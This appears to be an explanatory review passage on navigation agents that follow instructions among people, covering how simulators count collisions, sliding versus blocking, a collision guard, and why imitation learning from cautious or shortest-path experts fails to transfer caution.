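VLN-DT reached its goal about as often as VLN-CM did with the cautious expert's demonstrations (0.21 against 0.19 in seen buildings, 0.11 against 0.12 in unseen ones). It had somewhat fewer collisions per trip (0.30 against 0.38 in seen buildings, 0.37 against 0.42 in unseen ones). The collision penalty might explain part of that difference, but the two agents also have different architectures, and raising the penalty further brought no significant improvement.

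### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the expert comparison by December 2026. Dong and colleagues' rebuilt simulator was the most obvious place for one. They label the correct routes for continuous movement with a single A\*-based planner, which takes the shortest viable route and replans when something blocks it. They don't train a second set of agents on an expert that ignores people.

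Dong and colleagues compare agents trained with people present against agents trained without them. In unseen buildings, training with people lowered the total collision rate of the agent BEVBert from 5.72 to 4.71 and raised its success rate from 0.15 to 0.21. For their own agent, HA-VLN-VL, training with people raised the success rate from 0.06 to 0.14 but also the total collision rate from 3.97 to 6.63. The two kinds of training also differed in both simulator and instructions, so neither result isolates the effect of the demonstrations.

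The 2024 study has a similar contrast, and its comparison of the two experts helps to interpret it. Airbert reached its goal on 25% of trips in unseen buildings with people when it had trained only in empty ones. After retraining with people, it succeeded on 40% of trips if it had learned from the cautious expert and 41% if it had learned from the shortest-path expert. If the labels are right, Airbert gained from the new surroundings and instructions, and the expert's caution added nothing to its success rate.

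The robot trials in the 2024 study don't show whether training on the cautious expert reduces collisions either. Li and colleagues put a trained agent on a four-legged robot and sent it through offices. They show one run in which it walked around people to its goal and another in which it hit someone whose behaviour changed unexpectedly. Both runs are examples from one agent, and the trials had no agent trained on a different expert for comparison.

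More recent work has tried to reduce collisions by means other than a cautious expert. *HCSG* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly models what people are doing and where they will move. It reports a collision rate of 0.36 in unseen buildings, 34.5% lower than BEVBert's, and a success rate of 0.24. Pham's collision guard blocks risky forward moves without retraining the agent. In a simulator that stops an agent when it hits something, the guard reduced the number of steps with a collision by 62% to 98% across five agents, and success rates rose by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points.

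## How does the way collisions are counted change the answer?

Pham's guard reduced collisions and raised success, while the cautious expert of Li and colleagues lost about one arrival for each collision it avoided. Much of this difference probably comes from what happens to the agent after a collision. In the 2024 simulator, coming too close to someone adds one to a count and the agent carries on, but in the setting where the guard raised success, an agent that hits something stops. The definition of success and the frequency of collision checks also affect the results.

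### What the reported success rate measures

Li and colleagues write the success rate as

$$SR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}(c_i - a_i = 0)$$

where $c_i$ is the number of collisions on trip $i$ and $a_i$ is the number of human activities at critical nodes. The formula has no term for the distance to the goal.

The published results don't fit the formula. The shortest-path expert has a perfect success rate despite its collisions, which the formula rules out. For the student trained only on random walks, at most 62% of trips in seen buildings have a collision, so the formula would give a success rate of at least 0.38, but the reported figure is 0.03. Both results make sense if the reported success rate is the share of trips that end near the goal, with or without collisions.

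The formula would be a strange measure even if the code followed it. Suppose an agent passes one person at a critical node without colliding. Then $c_i - a_i$ is −1, which isn't zero, so the trip fails. An agent that collided with that person once would succeed. The code may avoid this problem by stopping the count at zero.

Counting a trip as a success only if the expert arrives without a collision would change the comparison between the two experts. Each trip with a collision has at least one, so the number of such trips can't exceed the number of collisions. In seen buildings, the shortest-path expert has 14 collisions per 100 trips, so it would succeed on at least 86% of trips. The cautious expert arrives on 89% of trips and has 4 collisions per 100, so it would succeed on between 85% and 89%. In unseen buildings, the shortest-path expert would succeed on at least 91% of trips and the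 cautious expert on 90% or 91%.

So the cautious expert would be at most 3 points ahead in seen buildings and at best tied in unseen ones. It mostly replaces trips that have a collision with trips that don't reach the goal, and this stricter measure counts both as failures. The same calculation can't rank the two students. In seen buildings, their ranges overlap, with 38% to 53% for the shortest-path expert's student and 32% to 50% for the cautious expert's.

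Dong and colleagues also require both, but they print only the collision part of their formula, and their results are compatible with either reading.

### Sliding along a wall or stopping at it

Pham and two co-authors measured how collisions affect whether agents reach their goals. Their benchmark, VLN-SAFE, runs existing agents in Habitat, a widely used simulator of indoor spaces. The agents follow written instructions and move in short steps rather than jumping between fixed viewpoints. Habitat uses a navigation mesh, a map of the floor area where the agent's body fits, and can handle a forward step that would leave this area in two ways. With sliding, it moves the agent to the nearest permitted point, so an agent that walks into a wall at an angle slides along it. With blocking, it rejects the step and the agent stays roughly where it was.

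Habitat sets a collision flag when the mesh shortens a forward step. If $p$ is the starting point, $p^*$ the point the agent tried to reach and $p'$ the point it actually reached, the flag is on when

$$\|p' - p\|^2 + 10^{-5} < \|p^* - p\|^2$$

Suppose an agent touching a wall tries to step 25 cm into it at 45 degrees. With sliding, it moves about 18 cm along the wall. The squared distance it moved (about 0.031 m²) is less than the squared distance it attempted (0.0625 m²), so the simulator flags a collision.

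Some navigation programs use a simpler test, which records a collision only if the agent barely moves. That test would miss this contact, because the agent moved 18 cm. When agents could slide along obstacles, the test recorded no collision in 78% to 88% of the trips with flagged contact.

Pham calls a trip a dirty success if the agent stops within 3 m of the goal but has at least one flagged step on the way. The dirty-success rate is the share of successful trips that are dirty:

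$$DSR = \frac{\text{successful trips with contact}}{\text{all successful trips}}$$

The six agents include two recurrent networks from 2020 (CMA and Seq2Seq), two large models that turn images and text into movements (OmniNav and StreamVLN), and two planners that build a graph of the building as they go (ETP-R1 and ETPNav). Each made the same 1,839 trips in unseen buildings under both settings, without retraining. All figures are percentages:

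| Agent | SR, sliding | SR, blocking | DSR, sliding | DSR, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5 | 31.4 | 56.8 | 48.4 |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6 | 50.5 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| ETPNav | 56.9 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 31.8 |
| StreamVLN | 56.0 | 27.7 | 38.5 | 17.6 |
| CMA | 30.2 | 12.1 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1 | 10.4 | 41.5 | 20.9 |

When sliding is allowed, 38.5% to 56.8% of successes include contact. The first contact typically comes before the halfway point, 32% to 46% of the way through the trip. ETP-R1's successes that include contact have five flagged steps on average.

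Blocking lowers success by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points and changes the ranking of the agents. OmniNav drops from first under sliding to third under blocking. If only clean successes count, OmniNav is fourth even under sliding, at about 29% of trips, compared with 38% for ETP-R1. The gap between ETPNav and StreamVLN grows from less than a point under sliding to almost 14 points under blocking. The two student agents of Li and colleagues differ by 3 points or less, so a change of simulator setting could easily reverse their order.

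The dirty-success rate falls under blocking for five of the six agents, but not because they move more carefully. The average share of steps with contact rises from 4–8% under sliding to 14–62% under blocking. The rate counts only trips that reach the goal, and on many trips an agent that touches something now gets stuck and never arrives. Of the trips that were dirty successes under sliding, 44% to 91% fail under blocking.

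So do 11% to 42% of the clean ones, which is odd because the mesh never blocks the agent on a trip without contact, so the trip should be identical in both settings. Either the agents behave slightly differently from run to run, or some contacts are too slight to set the flag but enough to block a step. Either way, flagged contact may not explain the whole fall in success.

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) describes agents that "cheat" in Habitat by sliding along walls, taking routes that appear to pass through them. These agents fail on a real robot, whose bump sensors make it stop on contact. Across nine navigation models, the correlation between success in simulation and success on the robot was only 0.18. Sliding is still Habitat's default, and only three of the papers Pham surveyed state which setting they used.

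The falls in Pham's table are for existing agents placed in a stricter simulator, and retraining might recover some of the lost success. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, trained agents by trial and error to find the place shown in a photograph. In tests without sliding, an agent with a pretrained vision system succeeded on 81.7% of trips if it had trained without sliding, and on 59.5% if it had trained with sliding. A simpler agent did worse after training without sliding, at 31.7% against 54.6%, apparently because it kept getting stuck and rarely saw the goal. Training the simpler agent with sliding first and then without it raised its success to 65.7%.

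### When avoiding contact raises success

Pham's guard sits between the agent and the simulator and checks each forward step before the agent takes it. It works as follows:

1. If an earlier forward step from the same position and heading moved the agent less than 1 cm, the guard vetoes the new one.
2. Otherwise, it uses a depth image, which records the distance to nearby surfaces, to estimate the gap between the agent's body and the nearest obstacle after the step. It vetoes the step if the gap would be less than 5 cm.
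3. After a veto, it looks for a clear direction up to 90 degrees to either side, makes the smallest turn that works, takes one step and returns control to the agent. If the agent was already about to stop, the guard lets it stop.
4. After three depth vetoes in a row, or twelve in one trip, it lets steps that look risky go ahead, so that a false alarm can't trap the agent.

The table shows five agents under blocking, with and without the guard. A collision event is an unbroken run of steps with contact, so an agent that pushes against a wall 20 times in a row has 20 collision steps but only one collision event.

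| Agent | SR (%) | Collision steps per trip | Collision events per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 50.5 → 57.4 | 18.1 → 3.2 | 2.60 → 2.65 |
| ETPNav | 41.5 → 52.2 | 21.1 → 3.0 | 2.15 → 2.51 |
| OmniNav | 31.4 → 60.7 | 18.7 → 7.1 | 3.36 → 6.27 |
| StreamVLN | 27.7 → 50.1 | 201.5 → 6.8 | 46.78 → 6.29 |
| CMA | 12.1 → 24.7 | 299.8 → 6.3 | 3.63 → 5.78 |

With the guard, every agent has fewer collision steps and more successes, but three agents have clearly more collision events and ETP-R1 has about the same number. Judged by events alone, OmniNav might seem nearly twice as dangerous with the guard. Pham explains that the guard breaks one long push into several short contacts, and that merging contacts close together in time brings every agent's event count below its original level.

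The guard raises success by keeping agents from getting stuck. For four of the five agents, at least 93% of the net gain comes from trips on which the agent got stuck without the guard. For StreamVLN, it is 79%. Under sliding, where contact rarely stops an agent, success barely changes, but the guard still removes 58% to 88% of collision steps.

A test on ETP-R1 under blocking tried each kind of veto alone. With only the memory of failed steps, success is 57.6%, about the same as with the full guard, but the share of trips that are clean successes stays at 29.1%. With only the depth check, success rises just 2.4 points, to 52.9%, but clean successes reach 39.2%. So most of the gain in success comes from not repeating a failed step, while avoiding the first contact mainly makes successful trips cleaner.

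Better foresight would help the agent both reach its goal and avoid contact. When the guard uses the navigation mesh instead of depth images and memory, the success rate reaches 62.6% and the clean success rate 61.3%. The agent then arrives almost as often as the unguarded agent does under sliding (64.6%), with hardly any contact. So when contact stops the agent, avoiding it doesn't have to reduce arrivals and can increase them.

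### Would the same hold for people?

These contacts are all with walls, furniture and other fixed parts of the building, because VLN-SAFE has no people or moving objects. Its flag doesn't measure force or harm, and nobody has tested the guard on a physical robot.

The guard as built would also protect people poorly. Its depth check can stop a step before any contact but misses some obstacles, and its memory of failed steps helps only after the agent has hit something, which is acceptable with a sofa but not with a person. Its 5 cm margin would let a robot pass someone at a distance that Li and colleagues count as a collision. A 1 m margin around every surface would keep the robot out of ordinary doorways, so the guard would have to recognise people and give them more room than furniture.

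The 2024 comparison is limited, though, because a collision in its simulator doesn't stop the agent. The shortest-path expert can still reach its goal after hitting someone, whereas the cautious expert may miss its goal because it avoided people. Part of the trade-off between arrival and safety therefore comes from the simulator's rules. If every collision ended the trip, the experts' arrival rates in seen buildings would be the stricter success rates calculated above: at least 86% for the shortest-path expert and 85% to 89% for the cautious one. Most of the shortest-path expert's 11-point lead could disappear. A real person might step aside and let the robot continue, or might stop it, so the true effect of caution on arrivals probably lies between these two cases.

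The newer simulator by Dong and colleagues comes closer to blocking the agent. When an agent moving continuously collides with a person, the simulator returns it to its previous position. An agent that keeps walking at someone can get stuck, so a cautious expert might reach its goal more often in that simulator, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### How close is too close, and how often does the simulator check?

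The collision count also depends on how close the agent must come to a person to register a collision. For movement between viewpoints, Dong and colleagues give this distance as 3 m in their main text, but their appendix still gives the 1 m used in the 2024 study. A circle with a 3 m radius has nine times the area of one with a 1 m radius, and their simulator has 627 people in this mode, up from 374. Both changes should raise the collision rate. Yet the total collision rate of the agent Airbert in unseen buildings is 0.30, only slightly above its 0.24 in 2024, so the code may still use 1 m.

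The shape of the people also affects the collision rate. When Dong and colleagues replaced the animated figures with cylinders, BEVBert's total collision rate fell from 5.11 to 3.25. They take this as evidence that the agent doesn't treat people as generic moving obstacles. The rate may also have fallen because a cylinder takes up less space than a person with outstretched arms, but they don't give the cylinder's size.

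How often the simulator checks for collisions can change the count even more. Suppose a person stands in the agent's path, halfway along a 2.4 m jump, and the simulator counts a collision at every check where the agent is less than 1 m away. If it checks only at the two ends of the jump, it counts no collisions, because the person is 1.2 m from each end. If it checks every 25 cm, it counts eight, and if it checks every 10 cm, it counts 19.

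Dong and colleagues ran a similar test on BEVBert in their continuous simulator. They varied the length of its steps and checked for collisions only at the end of each one:

| Step (m) | TCR, seen | CR, seen | SR, seen | TCR, unseen | CR, unseen | SR, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8.43 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 12.60 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 3.64 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 4.71 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 0.40 | 1.77 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 2.63 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
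| 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2.25 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In seen buildings, increasing the step length from 0.10 m to 1.00 m cuts the collision rate from 0.50 to 0.21 and the total collision rate by a factor of 20, while success rises by 6 points. If success requires a trip without collisions, as the written definition says, then failing to count a collision can also turn a failure into a success. Uncounted collisions might therefore explain both apparent improvements.

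As a control, Dong and colleagues treated each 1.00 m step as four steps of 0.25 m and checked for collisions after each one. In unseen buildings, the collision rate rose from 0.26 to 0.94, the total collision rate rose from 0.63 to 26.97, and the success rate fell from 0.26 to 0.004. The long steps had looked safe mainly because the agent could pass through people between checks.

The control probably changes more than how collisions are counted. A collision sends the agent back, so extra checks give it more chances to get stuck, and an agent committed to a full metre can't turn away after the first 0.25 m. That would explain why its collision rate is so much higher than the 0.55 of an agent that chooses each 0.25 m step separately.

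The agents in the 2024 expert comparison also jump from one viewpoint to another. Li and colleagues compare the agent's position with people's positions at each time step, when the agent is always at a viewpoint, so their counts probably leave out people whom an agent passes in mid-jump. This may lower the cautious expert's collision rate in particular, because it plans by removing the viewpoints that people affect, and those are the places where the simulator checks for collisions. A person standing between two viewpoints that remain open could be in its way without being counted in its collision rate of 0.01 to 0.04.

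## Why might an expert's caution fail to reach the student?

Li and colleagues' cautious expert comes too close to people far less often than their shortest-path expert does, yet the students trained on them differ by only 2 or 3 collisions per 100 trips. Even if collisions were counted perfectly, this mismatch would need explaining. The student may be unable to see the people its expert avoids. It may make small errors that lead it into situations its expert never faced. Or the two experts may act differently in too few training steps to affect training much.

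Researchers have proved that hidden information and accumulating errors can each make imitation fail, and the argument from rarity is based on simple arithmetic. But Li and colleagues tested none of these three explanations, so all three are conjectures about their 2024 result.

### The student learns an average

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) showed what happens when the expert acts on information the student lacks. The student must give the same action probabilities at all training steps where it has the same instruction and history of observations, because it cannot tell those steps apart. The expert may still act differently from one of these steps to the next, based on its extra information.

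Suppose the only choices are to detour or go straight. Let $p$ be the share of these steps at which the expert detours, and let $q$ be the student's probability of detouring. The average cross-entropy loss over these steps is

$$L(q) = -p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is zero where $p/q = (1-p)/(1-q)$, which means $q = p$. The loss rises on either side of that point, so the student does best by matching the expert's average. Weihs and colleagues prove the same for any number of actions:

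$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid s) \mid s \text{ looks like } o\right]$$

Here $s$ is the full situation, including what only the expert can see, and $o$ is the information available to the student. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent this average and that training finds the minimum. More demonstrations only make the estimate of the average more precise.

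### A person behind a blind corner

Suppose a person stands behind a corner in 20% of episodes. The cautious expert reads the person's position from the simulator, so it detours when someone is there and goes straight otherwise, but the student sees the same empty corridor in both cases.

The student therefore gives the detour a probability of 0.2, which results in an average loss of about 0.50. A probability of 0.5 would raise the loss to 0.69, and 0.99 would raise it to 3.69. If the student always takes its most likely action, it goes straight on every trip and collides on 20 in 100, as often as a student trained on the shortest-path expert.

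If the student instead picks actions at random according to its probabilities, it walks the extra distance of a detour on 20 trips in 100, as often as its expert did, but it does so whether or not someone is in the corridor. Sixteen of those detours avoid an empty corridor and only four avoid a person, so the student still collides on 16 trips in 100.

Now suppose an expert slows down at every blind corner, whether or not anyone is there. The average of its actions is "slow down", which the student can copy perfectly because it can see the corner. The student therefore learns the caution, though it loses some time on the 80 trips when the corridor is empty. It still has to react once the person comes into view, but slowing down gives it time to do so.

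Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, define a measure that separates these experts. Their action-prediction error is the average of

$$1 - \max_a \bar{\pi}(a)$$

where $\bar{\pi}(a)$ is the expert's probability of taking action $a$, averaged over everything that could be true given what the student has seen.

| Expert at the blind corner | Person there (20%) | Nobody there (80%) | What the student learns | Action-prediction error |
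|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path | straight | straight | straight, 1.0 | 0 |
| Cautious, knows who is there | detour | straight | detour, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slows at every blind corner | slow | slow | slow, 1.0 | 0 |

The student is equally unsure about the person in all three rows. This uncertainty only prevents copying when the expert's action depends on what the student doesn't know about the person. Song and colleagues also found that the expert trained for the target conditions was not always the best one to copy.

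### Knowing when it is safe to be fast

An expert that knows everyone's position never has to slow down in case someone is out of sight. It can pass a blind corner at full speed whenever it knows the corridor is empty, and the student copies that speed without knowing whether anyone is there.

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the danger with a puzzle called Poisoned Doors. One door opens with a code and gives a reward of 1. Of the remaining doors, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and only the expert knows which is which. The expert always opens the door worth 2, so the student learns to open one of the uncoded doors at random. With four doors in total, that earns −0.67 on average, while a student that learned the code would earn 1.

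In another test, the agent searches a grid for a goal and sees only a few cells in each direction. The test varied how far the student and the expert could see, with 25 training runs per setting. Students did nearly as well as their view allowed when the expert saw as far as they did. They did much worse when the expert saw even slightly further, although the largest differences in view did not always produce the worst students.

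Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, call an expert "inimitable" when its actions depend on information the student does not have. In their example, the student must choose between two doors, and the correct one earns a reward of 1. Listening first reveals which door is correct but reduces the reward by 0.1. The expert already knows, so it never listens, and its student learns to guess, earning 0.5 on average instead of the 0.9 it could get by listening. Similarly, a navigation student may need to glance round a corner, but a planner with a full map has no reason to demonstrate this.

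In a second version, nobody can listen, and the correct door earns 2 if it is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Copying the expert earns 0.75 on average, while always opening the left door earns 1. The student who copies earns less because the demonstrations show the expert's choices but not the rewards for them.

The blind corner has the same problem. As before, the direct route is 8 m, the detour is 14 m, and $\lambda$ is the number of extra metres worth walking to avoid one collision. If each collision counts as $\lambda$ metres, always going straight averages $8 + 0.2\lambda$ metres, and always detouring takes 14. A student that can't see the person should therefore always detour if $\lambda$ is above 30; at $\lambda = 50$, for example, going straight averages 18 metres. But behaviour cloning never uses $\lambda$, so the student goes straight however much the designer cares about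 collisions.

For $\lambda$ between 6 and 30, the informed expert is right to detour around the person, but the student is right to go straight because it lacks the expert's information, so a student that fails to copy the expert is not always making a mistake.

### Infinite data does not close the gap

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, proved how badly copying can fail. They construct a one-step problem with two hidden states, two observations and two actions. Even with infinite data, the copied policy falls short of the *student's* best possible policy by at least

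$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\gamma)}{4}$$

on a scale where the best reward for a step is 1. The number $\gamma$ measures how much the observations reveal about the hidden state, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything, and $\epsilon$ can be as small as we like. If $\epsilon$ is close to zero, the shortfall is about 0.2 when $\gamma = 0.2$ and about 0.025 when $\gamma = 0.9$. At a blind corner the observation is the same with or without the person, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ of zero.

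This proves that such problems exist, but not that every navigation task is one of them. Cai and colleagues also show that copying works with a manageable amount of data if the first observation reveals the starting state and each later state can be determined from the previous state, the last action and the new observation. The student can then keep track of everything the expert knows. A robot entering an unfamiliar home doesn't meet this condition if it can't tell whether someone is in the next room.

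### How much is hidden in the 2024 simulator?

Less is hidden from the student there than at the blind corner. People are visible from far more viewpoints than they pass through, so the student can often see someone before it reaches them. The student in the expert comparison also seems to have had a panoramic view, so the people it fails to see are mostly behind walls or have not yet walked onto the route. The instructions can also help, for example by mentioning a couple on the balcony before the student gets there.

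Memory can narrow the gap further if people are predictable. Song and colleagues proved, for a simplified class of problems, that a student can grow more certain of the hidden state when the world changes deterministically, but that random changes can keep the student uncertain however much it remembers. About half of the people in the 2024 simulator stay within a metre of where they started, so a student that has seen them once should be able to estimate roughly where they are later.

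The people also appear to be in the same places on every trip, since the written instructions refer to them. In the training buildings, a student could learn from the furniture that someone stands around a particular corner. The expert's average action there would no longer be a mixture of different responses, and the imitation gap would close. If hidden people were the main problem, the cautious expert's student should have had an advantage in the buildings it trained in. Instead, it collided slightly more there, which may be chance but doesn't support the idea that the imitation gap explains the whole result.

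### How small errors add up

A student can also fail when it sees everything its expert sees. Suppose its actions differ from the expert's at a share $\epsilon$ of the steps in the expert's own trips, and a trip has $T$ steps. The chance of at least one mistake on a trip is then at most $T\epsilon$. After a mistake, the student may be somewhere the demonstrations don't cover, and in the worst case it does everything wrong from then on. If a bad step costs at most 1, that adds at most $T$ to the cost of the trip. Multiplying the two gives the bound

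$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the average cost of a trip. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, first derived this quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues note that some problems really do reach it, so no cleverer proof could remove the square for behaviour cloning in general.

DAgger trains the student on the states it reaches by itself, and its bound replaces one factor of $T$ with a number $u$:

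$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy on the states the students reached during training, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with $T$. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of a trip if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The result also requires at least a number of training rounds roughly proportional to $uT$.

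With an error of 1% in both cases, and leaving out the constant, the limits on the extra cost are:

| Steps per trip | Behaviour cloning, $T^2\epsilon$ | DAgger, $u = 1$ | DAgger, $u = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

If each collision has a penalty of 1, behaviour cloning could in the worst case lead to four extra collisions on a 20-step trip, though a typical student does much better.

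DAgger's advantage depends on $u$ being small, meaning the expert can quickly recover from the student's mistakes. If one wrong step can ruin the rest of the trip, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the two bounds are the same. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can ask the expert what to do. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews the same limit and notes that $u$ is not guaranteed to be small in general.

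The cautious expert of Li and colleagues might recover poorly from the mistakes that matter. Its map leaves out every viewpoint that people affect, so if the student has mistakenly moved to one of them, the A\* search has no starting point. The published algorithm doesn't cover this case. The shortest-path expert always has a route, though it may lead past the person again.

### Few examples of getting out of trouble

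An expert that avoids trouble rarely demonstrates how to escape it. Ross and colleagues saw this in the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, using a planner with full access to the game's state as the expert. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A student trained only on its demonstrations often got stuck against an obstacle because it had never seen a jump from that position. Adding more of the expert's demonstrations did not help.

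The cautious navigation expert similarly gives its student few examples of what to do after coming too close to people. In seen buildings, the student comes too close more than four times as often as the expert does.

The shortest-path expert's demonstrations do not teach a student to avoid people either, because that expert keeps walking when it meets someone. But walking past the person ends the encounter. A student of the cautious expert might instead hesitate beside the person and collide several times, which would explain its higher collision total in seen buildings.

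The published figures do not support this. Dividing the total collision rate by the collision rate gives a number proportional to the average number of collisions on trips that have at least one. In seen buildings, the result is 0.29 for both students (0.18 ÷ 0.63 and 0.15 ÷ 0.52). In unseen buildings, it is 0.36 for the cautious expert's student and 0.38 for the other. Once they have come too close to someone, the two students seem to repeat the mistake about equally often.

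It is also unclear how much covariate shift to expect, because Li and colleagues describe their training in two ways. They define the correct label as the expert's next action "from the current location to the goal", which would suit training on states the student reaches, as in DAgger. But they also say the labels for their own agent, VLN-CM, come from the expert's trajectory, as in behaviour cloning.

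### How a hidden person becomes a compounding error

The imitation gap can cause the errors that then compound. If the blind corner is one step on a 20-step route and the student copies the expert perfectly at every other step, the student goes wrong only at the corner, on 20% of trips. Its average error per step is 0.2 ÷ 20, or 1%, so an engineer who measured only how often the student predicts the expert's action would see 99% accuracy.

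In the worst case, that error causes four extra collisions per trip under behaviour cloning and 0.2 under DAgger with $u = 1$. The DAgger figure equals the rate at which the student meets the person behind the corner. DAgger can teach the student to back away after the first collision, but it can't prevent that collision, because the expert's labels at the corner are still a mixture of "detour" and "straight".

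Song and colleagues have evidence that this kind of error matters in practice. They trained students to control simulated walking bodies, using experts that could see the full state, and varied the task length from 50 to 450 steps. Behaviour cloning's shortfall grew strongly with length, and DAgger's grew less. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, with experts the student could copy exactly, had found little dependence on length. Song and colleagues conclude that the more fundamental cause is probably the student's inability to represent the expert's behaviour, rather than a shortage of demonstrations.

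### In how few steps do the experts disagree?

People directly affect 8.16% of the simulator's viewpoints, but the two experts probably choose different actions at a much smaller share of training steps. If nobody affects the shortest route, the cautious expert takes it too, so the demonstrations are the same.

Li and colleagues count 3,666 activities that act as obstacles in a dataset of 21,567 instructions, so at most 17% of the instructions can have such an obstacle. Adding the activities at the start or end of a route raises the limit to 27%. Even on these trips, the experts may disagree at only one or two steps, around the fork where the detour begins. Once the agent is well along the detour, carrying on is usually the shortest way to the goal, so both experts would do so.

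If 17% of trips have one such fork and each trip has 10 steps, the experts disagree at 1.7% of steps. If each trip has 20 steps, for example because the agent has to turn before it moves, they disagree at 0.85% of steps.

A student that gives the cautious expert's action a probability of 0.9 at both ordinary steps and forks has an average training loss of 0.105. The next table shows its loss if it has not learned the detours and gives them a probability of only 0.1. The last column shows how far the student would have to raise its probability at ordinary steps to reduce its loss as much as learning every detour would.

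| Steps where the experts disagree | Loss without the detours | Equivalent gain at ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8.16% | 0.285 | none is large enough |
| 1.7% | 0.143 | 0.90 → 0.935 |
| 0.85% | 0.124 | 0.90 → 0.917 |

At a share of 8.16%, learning the detours would reduce the loss more than learning everything that remains at ordinary steps. At the more realistic shares, recognising doorways or stairs slightly better reduces the loss as much as learning every detour. Yet the forks account for nearly all of the difference in collisions between the two experts.

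The written instructions make it even easier for the student to ignore the expert's detours. They describe the shortest route before people were added, so at a fork the expert's action may contradict the instruction. In the 10-step example, a student that only follows the instruction matches the cautious expert at about 98% of steps.

Rarity slows learning, but with enough training a student can still learn uncommon cases it can recognise, because cross-entropy is high for a confident wrong answer. The 2024 run in which 3% of random-walk data doubled VLN-CM's collisions suggests, if it is reliable, that a small share of the data can have a large effect.

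### How to tell the explanations apart

A designer could test whether rarity is the cause by giving more weight to the steps where the presence of people changes the expert's choice. If each of these steps counts ten times, their share of the training weight rises from 1.7% to about 15%. This should help the student learn the detour when it can see the person.

At a blind corner, the same change has a different effect. Counting the detours $w$ times turns the student's probability of detouring into

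$$q = \frac{0.2w}{0.2w + 0.8}$$

This passes one half when $w$ is greater than 4. The student then detours at every such corner, including on the 80% of trips when nobody is there, because it still can't tell when the person is present. So the designer would also need to check how many of the new detours were unnecessary.

The existing agents could provide evidence without retraining. For each collision, a researcher could record whether the person was in view before the step that caused it, and whether the student had already left the expert's route. Extra collisions with people who were out of view would suggest an imitation gap, while extra collisions after an earlier mistake would suggest covariate shift. If most of the extra collisions involve visible people on an otherwise correct route, the better explanations are rarity and a network that is poor at recognising people.

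A more direct test would be to give the student the positions of all the people and train it again on each expert separately. If the student of the cautious expert then collided with people much less often than the other student, the missing information was the main obstacle. If both students still collided equally often, giving robots better sensors would not be enough to pass on the expert's caution.

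## Which expert gets students to the goal most often?

The shortest-path expert always reaches its goal. Researchers have tested whether it is also the best one to copy when there are no people to avoid, using a task called object-goal navigation. The agent starts in an unfamiliar building with the name of a type of object, such as "chair", but no map or directions. It has to search for one and stop close to it, usually within 1 m, in at most 500 steps.

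### Copying people who have to search

For *Habitat-Web*, Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022) paid online workers to steer a simulated robot through scanned buildings from a web browser. The workers saw only the view from the robot's camera, so they had to search for the target object. They averaged 243 steps per demonstration, compared with 67 for a planner that was given the location of the nearest target object.

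Judged by its own trips, the planner is the better expert. It always found the object, while the workers found it within the step limit on 88.9% of trips. The planner also scored far higher on success weighted by path length (SPL), a common measure of efficiency:

$$SPL = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i \frac{\ell_i}{\max(\ell_i, p_i)}$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if trip $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route, and $p_i$ is the distance the agent travelled. A successful trip that covers twice the shortest distance counts as half a success. The planner's SPL was 94.9% and the workers' was 39.9%.

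The students ranked in the opposite order from their experts. A student trained by behaviour cloning on 114,000 shortest paths found the object on 4.4% of trips in new buildings. One trained on 35,000 human demonstrations, which contain a similar number of steps, found it on 31.6%. Doubling the human data to 70,000 demonstrations raised this to 35.4%, slightly above the 34.6% achieved by the best agent trained by trial and error at the time.

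A planner that knows where the chair is never searches for it, so its demonstrations contain no searching. This is another example of the imitation gap, with a hidden object instead of a hidden person. The student trained on human demonstrations saw 72% of the floor area on an average trip, compared with 31% for the student trained on shortest paths. It also often peeked into rooms, which the shortest-path student rarely did.

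### Three experts with 12 million steps each

*PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) added a third expert, which uses frontier exploration. A frontier is the edge between floor the robot has seen and floor it hasn't. The expert builds a map as it moves from frontier to frontier. Once it detects the object, it takes the shortest route there on its map. It explores the same way whatever object it is looking for.

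The study gave each student about 12 million steps of demonstrations and tested it in new buildings:

| Expert | Demonstrations | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 240,000 | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Frontier exploration | 70,000 | 44.9% | 21.5% |
| Human | 77,000 | 64.1% | 27.1% |

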